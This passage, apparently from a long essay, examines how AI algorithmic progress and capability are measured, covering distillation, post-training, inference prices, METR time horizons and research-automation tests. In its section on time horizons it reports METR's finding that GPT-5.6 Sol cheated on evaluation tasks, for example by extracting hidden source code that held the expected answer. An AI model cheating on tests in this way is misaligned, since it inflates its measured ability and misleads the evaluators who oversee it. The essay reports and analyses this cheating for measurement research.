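|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |

If newer models knew more, they should have done better in both formats. Most of their advantage on these tests seems to come from skill at answering multiple-choice questions. Memorisation of test questions is a less likely explanation, since practice on MMLU-style material was enough to close the gaps on ARC and HellaSwag.

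Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of compute and found that the improvement since November 2023 was about six times smaller after equal practice. With θ close to zero, newer and older models need about the same compute to reach the same score, so the compute-equivalent gain between the two generations is close to 1×.

This weakens one of Ho's supporting examples. He compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model that used the same training compute but scores far higher on MMLU, and derives a gain of 2–5× a year. Part of that gain could come from practice with the test format. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, since gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and much newer than any model in the study. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction and chat models, but they have no results for models that reason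 at length.

Whether models should be compared after equal practice is debatable. A customer who wants a model to solve mathematics problems today doesn't care that an older one could have learned to. But an AGI would have to handle many tasks for which nobody has prepared exercises, and on those tasks the newer models would lose the part of their lead that comes from practice.

### Who pays for the teacher

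With distillation, the main problem is which compute to count. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training run, which here makes the gain look like more than 30×, even though DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT.

Suppose a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher model. Reaching a given score below the teacher's takes 10²⁴ FLOP with ordinary training, or 10²³ FLOP for a student model that learns from the teacher's outputs. Counting only the student's run gives a tenfold gain. Including the teacher's training brings the first student's total to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times as much as ordinary training. Distillation uses less compute overall than ordinary training only when at least 12 students share the teacher.

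*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and compared them by prediction loss. If a teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a compute budget that grows with the student's size. If a developer wants only one student and must also train the teacher, ordinary training is better. With enough data or compute, ordinary training always does at least as well as distillation. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it closely enough.

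Distillation can therefore produce a high catch-up rate even when the frontier doesn't improve. If nobody trains a better teacher for two years, but developers need ten times less compute each year to distil the old one, the catch-up rate is 10× a year. Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for frontier models, but sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

Byrnes and one of his commenters debated how long such a catch-up rate can last. The commenter argued that distillation gives a single jump, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that this is enough to keep costs falling. For example, if one developer distils an older Claude model into 100 billion parameters and another distils a newer, stronger Claude into 40 billion, the two student models may score the same. The commenter largely accepted this for students of a fixed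 size. On Byrnes's account, though, the savings continue only while someone keeps paying for better teacher models, so the catch-up rate depends on progress at the frontier.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate for this reason, and because large amounts of synthetic data could distort it. But they could exclude only the models they knew were distilled. If a developer mixes another model's outputs into its ordinary training data and doesn't report it, the saving still appears as algorithmic progress.

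### Post-training

The broadest survey of post-training gains dates from 2023, before reasoning models. Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the compute-equivalent gain from individual techniques that developers or users apply after initial training. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 20×.

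| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Toolformer | Over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200× |
| Learning from a teacher's explanations | About 10× on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
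| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5×, and the training behind them usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The InstructGPT row shows how much the size of a gain depends on the test. Initial training had hardly prepared the model to follow instructions, so a little targeted training helped as much as an enormous amount of additional text prediction would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. Multiplying the gains together would make no sense, and Davidson and colleagues didn't know how far they would add up or how they would change with scale. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure.

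There are few newer estimates. Ho's review for Epoch AI lists a gain of roughly 10× from early reasoning models, which he and Berg found on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. This gain comes from a single change in the kind of model, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. The only yearly figure in the review is 3×, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, where the company calls it an informal estimate and gives no reasoning.

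Ho's own guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, is meant to include post-training. Multiplying the older threefold rate by Anthropic's threefold would give 9×, close to his guess, but he doesn't derive it that way, and the two gains may overlap. A better estimate is hard to make because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. In 2023, fine-tuning used so little compute that leaving it out made little difference. If developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning and outsiders still count only the initial run, they will mistake part of that extra compute for algorithmic progress.

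## Which costs are counted: training, inference and price per task

A developer can also use less compute in training and more each time the model answers a question. Reasoning models do this on a large scale, which is why Shah thought training compute had become a poorer guide to what a result costs.

The roughly tenfold gain that Ho and Berg's analysis for Epoch AI found for early reasoning models took little extra training. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to o1's training compute. But reasoning models write far more text before they answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with its extended thinking switched off, and switching it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20.

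Ho and Berg used those two modes to attribute roughly half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. If the total gain is 10×, each half is a factor of about 3.2, and a user who limits the model's thinking loses the half that comes from longer thinking. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Ho and Berg consider plausible but can't confirm.

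An invented example shows when the trade pays off. Suppose a company has a model with 200 billion parameters that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The company wants a higher score and has two ways to get it:

| Route | Training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model three times as large | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP |
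| Add reasoning training and write 15 times as many tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The reasoning model uses 7.8 × 10²⁵ fewer FLOP in training but 2.4 × 10¹⁵ more FLOP per answer, so the extra inference compute cancels the training saving after about 33 billion answers. That number is huge for a research project but not for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Developers also make the opposite trade by training a small model on much more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so that each answer takes less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. This would count as a tenfold gain in efficiency if only inference were measured and as a loss if only training were, even though it involves no new technique.

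### Two models and three measures

Once spending on answers affects the score, a model no longer has one score. It has a curve, s(x), the score it reaches after spending x. A July 2026 note by METR reviews the ways of turning such curves into a single number. Three of them matter here:

- Score at fixed spending is s(x) for a chosen budget x. Most published benchmark results are of this kind, though the budget often goes unreported.
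- Spending at fixed score is the smallest x at which the model reaches a chosen score. Studies of falling prices use this measure.
- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the model does at least as well as a human who spends the same amount.

The spending can be money, tokens or time, but comparisons with people usually need money. Here are two invented models and a human, with x in dollars and budgets from $1 to $10,000:

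Model A: s = 30 + 10 × log₁₀(x), up to a maximum of 50

Model B: s = 20 × log₁₀(x)

H: s = x ÷ 50

Model A does well on small budgets but gains nothing beyond $100. Model B starts badly and keeps improving.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for $10 | 40 | 20 | A |
| Score for $1,000 | 50 | 60 | B |
| Spending for a score of 40 | $10 | $100 | A |
| Spending for a score of 60 | Unreachable | $1,000 | B |
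| Expenditure horizon | $2,500 | About $3,550 | B |
| Largest saving compared with a human | $2,400 | About $2,200 | A |

The last row shows another measure from METR's note. At its best point, Model A does work for $100 that would cost $2,500 from a human, while Model B does about $2,640 worth of work for about $434. Although Model B has the longer horizon, an employer who switched to human labour at the right moment would save more with Model A.

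If Model B is the successor to Model A, efficiency has fallen to a tenth at a score of 40, and there is no ratio to calculate at 60. As with training curves, a single multiplier describes the change only if the whole curve moves left on a logarithmic axis without changing shape. METR doubts that new models usually shift the curve this way, and suspects that they improve most at high spending.

### The price of a fixed score

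Developers rarely publish how much compute an answer takes, so researchers who want to measure inference efficiency mostly use prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected old copies of Artificial Analysis' price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on its benchmarks. Multiplying the tokens by the prices gave the cost of running a whole benchmark, and for each benchmark they fitted

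ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × years

At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) a year. The main results use only best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The table gives the yearly fall with 90% intervals. GPQA Diamond is part of the GPQA science test, and Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | All best-value models | Open weights only | Open weights, hardware gains removed |
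|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8×) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32×) | Too few models | Too few models |

The first column gives the headline result, a fall of roughly 5–10× a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified, which has only 13 data points in this group, includes the possibility of no fall.

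Gundlach and colleagues derived an algorithmic rate from this in two steps. First, they took the trend for open models as the technical one and attributed the rest of the decline to shrinking profit margins. Any company can run a model with open weights, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. Second, they removed the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3×. Everything in that remainder counts as algorithmic, including better data and distillation.

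Gundlach and colleagues make a small error when they adjust for hardware. They treat the cost of computation as falling 30% a year, so they divide by 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). In the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. This correction would give 3.5× and 3.6×, changing the estimates by far less than the width of their intervals.

The choice of models matters much more. Among all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year, less than hardware improvements alone would produce. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers aim for speed or for abilities that the benchmark doesn't test. That's reasonable, but it means 3× describes the cheapest models for a given score rather than the typical new model.

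*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the 3.2× figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress and notes that the figure is close to the rate for initial training. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because if developers spend more on training to make answers cheaper, the price of a fixed score falls while training efficiency stays the same.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that how fast costs fall depends on the score. Costs fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7 in the lowest. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may reduce costs more at high scores. In the 40–60% band, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones, which looks more like a price war than a technical advance.

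Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3–18× a year. Both trends can hold at once because the best model keeps changing, and each new one tends to use more computation. Some of the progress in scores therefore comes from spending more on each run. Among best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after Gundlach and colleagues controlled for the cost of the run. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without making each answer more expensive.

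### Price per token and price per task

Much faster declines are in circulation. Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at or above a given benchmark score and found that the price per token fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score. The best-known figure is 40× a year for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. The prices behind the figures explain much of the spread:

| Level to match | First and last model | Price per million tokens | Period | Yearly fall |
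|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, a coding test | GPT-3.5 Turbo → Phi 4 | $3.25 → $0.12 | 18 months | 9× |
| GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 → Phi 4 | $37.50 → $0.12 | 21 months | 40× |
| GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o → Phi 4 | $7.50 → $0.12 | 7 months | About 900× |

All three lines end with the same model, Microsoft's Phi 4, at the same price. The 900× line includes only four models and covers seven months, so most of its steepness comes from one cheap release soon after an expensive one. Epoch AI warned that its fastest declines were also the most recent and might not last. The rates also come from fitted lines. Between GPT-4 and Phi 4, the actual price fell about 26× a year, compared with the fitted rate of 40×.

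With so few points, even the type of regression matters. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, a forum analysis, gives three halving times, all from the same data, for the cost of a fixed score on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark. The halving time is 2.43 months (about 31× per year) assuming the errors are in the costs, 1.03 months (about 3,200×) assuming they are in the dates, and 1.41 months (about 370×) allowing for both.

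Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower price declines than Epoch AI. They covered a later period, had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, and measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token. The last difference matters because reasoning models can write many more tokens for the same task. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes 15 times as many, the task costs 50% more.

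*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies methods from official inflation statistics to AI prices. One standard method tracks the price of each product over time. By this method, AI models' prices per token fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. Zhu's preferred index estimates how price varies with capability each month, and uses this to calculate the price of a fixed level of capability. That index fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

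This is much slower than the 5–10× that Gundlach and colleagues found for best-value models, partly because Zhu measured prices across the whole market rather than the cheapest model at one level. Even the lowest prices in his data fell more slowly than in the earlier studies, which cover other periods and scores. The decline also came in steps, with half of it in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and the smaller versions of GPT-5 went on sale. The index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

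Zhu's index has the same weakness as the efficiency estimates based on the ECI, because it too depends on the spacing of a capability scale. When he removed six benchmarks whose scores suggested that test questions had leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed (a correlation of 0.998). But the yearly fall shrank by more than half under two of his three ways of handling measurement error.

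Zhu concluded that his data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task, and they don't establish a rise either. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that it applied to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about 13× a year since 2023, but Zhu can't test their claim because his data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. For now, the fall in price per task since 2025 is much less certain than the fall in price per token.

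### Tasks that older models could not do

All these price studies need an older model that reached the same score, so they can't measure progress on tasks that no earlier model could do. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models for the British government, tested how much of recent progress is on such tasks.

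The main experiment used three generations of Anthropic's Opus models and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and could submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts, the model learned whether each answer was right. The study also reused results from a partly different group of models on a set of hacking challenges.

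They then separated improvements in reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves at least twice. For those tasks, efficiency is the number of tokens the model writes to solve one, and reliability is how often it succeeds.

| Benchmark | Newer models solve more tasks | Newer models use fewer tokens per solved task | Newer models are more reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
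| Hacking challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierMath | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| HealthBench (medicine) | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from reach and reliability. The effects on token use were similar when they kept only tasks that every model could solve, so harder tasks, which take more tokens, do not fully explain why newer models look inefficient.

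A test with a small fixed token budget would also have understated the newer models' lead on FrontierMath. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, but the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

An efficiency multiplier can't quantify a new model's ability to reach scores that the old model can't reach at any cost. At a fixed score, the multiplier is the old model's spending divided by the new model's, so it is infinite if the old model never reaches that score. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time gives an expected cost of $5 per solution, but the expected cost is infinite if the model never succeeds.

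Averaging cost over many tasks can hide differences in which tasks each model solves. Suppose an old model solves 50 of 100 tasks for $1 each. A new model solves the same 50 for $0.50 each, plus 20 harder ones for $50 each. Efficiency has doubled on the shared tasks, but the average cost per solved task has risen from $1 to $14.64. Neither number adequately reflects the value of solving the 20 tasks that the old model could not, which may be the most valuable part of the improvement.

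In practice it's hard to tell an impossible task from a very expensive one. If a model fails five times out of five, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 45% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). An older model might also succeed where it failed in this study if it had ten times the tokens or better tools. FrontierMath, where reach improved most, contributed only 12 problems. The study shows that newer models solved tasks that older ones didn't solve within generous limits, which is a somewhat weaker claim than that the older ones couldn't have solved them at any price. The difference may not matter much for forecasting, because a multiplier of a million is no more useful than an infinite one if nobody can measure it.

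### The expenditure horizon on NanoGPT

METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, where the score is the percentage cut in training time. To do this, it had to estimate what people spend to get the same improvement. Two leading contributors recalled about 140 hours of work on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI system that read the code behind all the records gave a roughly similar answer after METR corrected for its tendency to underestimate. METR settled on 16 hours per 1%, at $150 an hour, and rounded the result to $2,500.

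METR then let six AI models work on the code by themselves, starting from the 78th record, 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own tokens and on 32 H100 chips. Experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost in most runs. Chance variation in training times made the models' progress look larger than it was, so METR reran their solutions.

After that check, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, and their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, ending about 1.5% faster than the starting record, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached the target, because he considered them too closely fitted to that exact target.

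The estimate of human costs has a large effect on the horizons:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR considers the ranking roughly stable, although GPT-5.5 is ahead in the first row. The $14,400 figure is more than the intended budget for any model, so it was apparently extrapolated from Opus 4.8's curve.

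The human cost could reasonably be put above $2,500, because METR counted only the hours that went into particular records. One contributor reported another 500 hours or so of thinking and discussion over the year, equal to about 30% of the 1,650 hours that METR estimated for everyone's work on all the records. METR also left out the time spent on the academic papers that supplied some of the ideas.

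Even the longer horizons are small next to the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates for the whole speedrun. METR concludes that AI systems working alone have had little effect on the speedrun's progress, but it didn't test people working with AI help, who may do much better than either alone. The Decoder, in its article on the expenditure horizon, notes that the experiment also left out newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The later record by Recursive's AI system cut the time by about 3%. At METR's rate, that improvement would take about $7,400 of human labour, but we can't compare the human and AI costs without knowing what Recursive spent.

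## Benchmarks of long and economically useful work

Whether a benchmark bears on AGI depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* uses a similar definition, AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. Some forecasters watch for a narrower event, the automation of AI research, because a system that could do that research might then develop the other capabilities that the broader definitions require.

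Each definition supports the argument that a benchmark bears on near-term AGI if success on it would imply that AI can automate the work in question. Success implies this only if the tasks cover the work and an employer would accept the passing mark under ordinary working conditions.

The share of a job that a benchmark covers matters more than it may seem. Suppose AI does 60% of the hours in a research project instantly and people must do the rest. The project then goes 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4), and further improvement on the automated 60% can't speed it up. AI could therefore score perfectly on tests of that 60% while AI research still depended on people.

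Failing a long task can be more informative than completing one. A model that can't finish a clearly specified ten-hour programming task can't replace a programmer, even if finishing it would prove little. Second Thoughts applied this reasoning to METR's first time-horizon study in 2025, and concluded that the study was evidence against the most aggressive AGI forecasts but otherwise showed little about when AGI would arrive.

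### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. The original suite ranged from 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems designed to take a full working day. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on it, most fell within the old confidence intervals.

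Each model then attempts the tasks in a harness that lets it run code, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

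80% horizon = h ÷ 2^(1.386 ÷ β)

If β is 0.69, the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons.

The table combines values from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, with one for Opus 4.5 from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and one for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's tracker.

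| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

At 80% reliability, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

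The last two rows are much less certain than the others. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few that could show where it fails. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the human completion times for long tasks are also more often guesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, so the lower bound for Mythos Preview reflects the limits of the test as well as the model's ability.

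Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these errors included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This would matter a great deal for the date at which models reach month-long tasks, but it would not change the doubling time. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its longest tasks to its best testers. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent models would have longer horizons than METR reports.

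A constant doubling time also doesn't mean that ability rises steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from the data, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range. Later models had to improve more for each doubling, so the chart understates their progress.

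How METR treats cheating has become a serious problem for the measure. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

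In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, passing 20 by cheating and failing 40. If β is 0.69 and we use only these attempts, the model's 50% horizon is 5.3 hours when cheating counts as failure, 8 hours when the cheating attempts are dropped, and 12 hours when they count as success. Counting cheating as failure seems right for an employer who wants honest work, but it may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible.

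The time horizon can serve as evidence about AGI because it puts models from different years on one scale, which has an obvious meaning for employers. In about three and a half years, the time horizon for programming rose from half a minute to more than a working day. Much of AI research is programming, so a continued rise would remove one of the main obstacles to automating that research.

The objection to METR's tasks is that they are cleaner than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves working with others, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Lee points out that people in a workplace may disagree about what needs doing and even about whether it was done well. Success on METR's tasks therefore implies only that AI can automate work that someone else has already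 specified and can easily check.

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers, but models were weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR's ratings for evaluation design still rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, though two ratings are too few to establish a rate of improvement.

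### Tests of AI research

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt to compare AI agents and people directly on AI research. It has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. Wijk and colleagues, who built it, collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a total budget of two hours per problem, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

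Those agents are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it gives people and AI the same problems, hardware and scoring. The results also show why a single time limit can mislead, since the two-hour result alone would have suggested that AI had overtaken experts in 2024. However, RE-Bench covers only part of a researcher's work. Each problem has a fixed goal and a score that participants can check as they work, whereas a researcher must also decide which problems are worth the effort. An AI that beat experts on all seven problems at every time limit would be an excellent research engineer but might still choose bad projects.

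*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer METR pilot, measures how much AI helps a person with such a problem. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8×. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. Because the pilot compares two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI.

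Anthropic's test uses an efficiency gain as the score. The company gives each new Claude model a slow program for training a small language model and asks it to make the program faster without spoiling the result. Anthropic reported average speedups of about 3× for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52× for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

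Both speedups are ratios of old to new running time for the same training job, much like the speedrun's. Every model starts from the same slow program, so the score measures how much of the program's waste the model can remove. The rise from 3× to 52× therefore doesn't mean that training algorithms became 17 times as efficient in a year. The best of METR's six models gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun code, from which contestants had already removed most of the waste. Frontier training code probably resembles the speedrun code more than it resembles Anthropic's starting program, because a company that spends billions on chips has good reason to tune its code.

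The test still deserves some weight, because writing faster training code is part of how algorithmic progress happens, and Opus 4 fell short of a person's working day while Mythos Preview went far past it. It is unclear how far, but if each further factor of four took a person another four to eight hours, 52× would correspond to roughly 11 to 23 hours of work. Later gains are usually harder to find, so the true figure could be much higher, or a person might never reach 52×. METR notes that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 now reports several research tasks, each with a score that a person reached after a set time, such as 8 or 40 hours. Anthropic runs these tests on its own models, and speed is easy to check, so they are weak evidence about research that lacks such a target.

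### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has published results on the tasks its own researchers give to AI agents. Because the researchers wanted the output, these tasks are better evidence about automating research than problems invented for a test. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is compatible with calling the system an intern, since interns need supervision, but such a system is well short of automated research. Agents also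 spent very few of their tokens on high-level planning.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, gives success rates for agents working on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code to run finished models. Some parts of research could therefore be automated quickly while people continue to do most of the others.

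Naam considers such data strong evidence against forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are 33 and 41 times as high. He acknowledges that part of the gap comes from how one measures human time. METR's testers are generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might need as little as a tenth of their time. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about 3× and 4×.

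Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. The choice of 80% matters here. Putting OpenAI's figures into METR's equation, with the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), gives these rough horizons:

| Reliability | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
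| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than those in OpenAI's two groups, although the October value agrees with Naam's. The 50% horizon on real tasks has grown only a little more slowly than the four-month doubling reported for METR's original suite, while the 80% horizon has barely changed. The fitted curve became flatter between March and October, which means agents improved most on the longer tasks and still often failed at short ones.

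Which row matters more depends on whether someone checks the work. A researcher who can spot a failed attempt quickly can benefit from an agent that succeeds half the time. An agent that must complete ten steps in a row without supervision, each with an 80% chance of success, will succeed only 11% of the time. Full automation needs the higher reliability, so Naam's objection is stronger against forecasts of AGI than against claims that AI already speeds up research. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate higher-level work than they did in January, so the trend in either row may understate the agents' improvement.

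The researchers find the agents valuable. In an OpenAI survey, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or in a separate question 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

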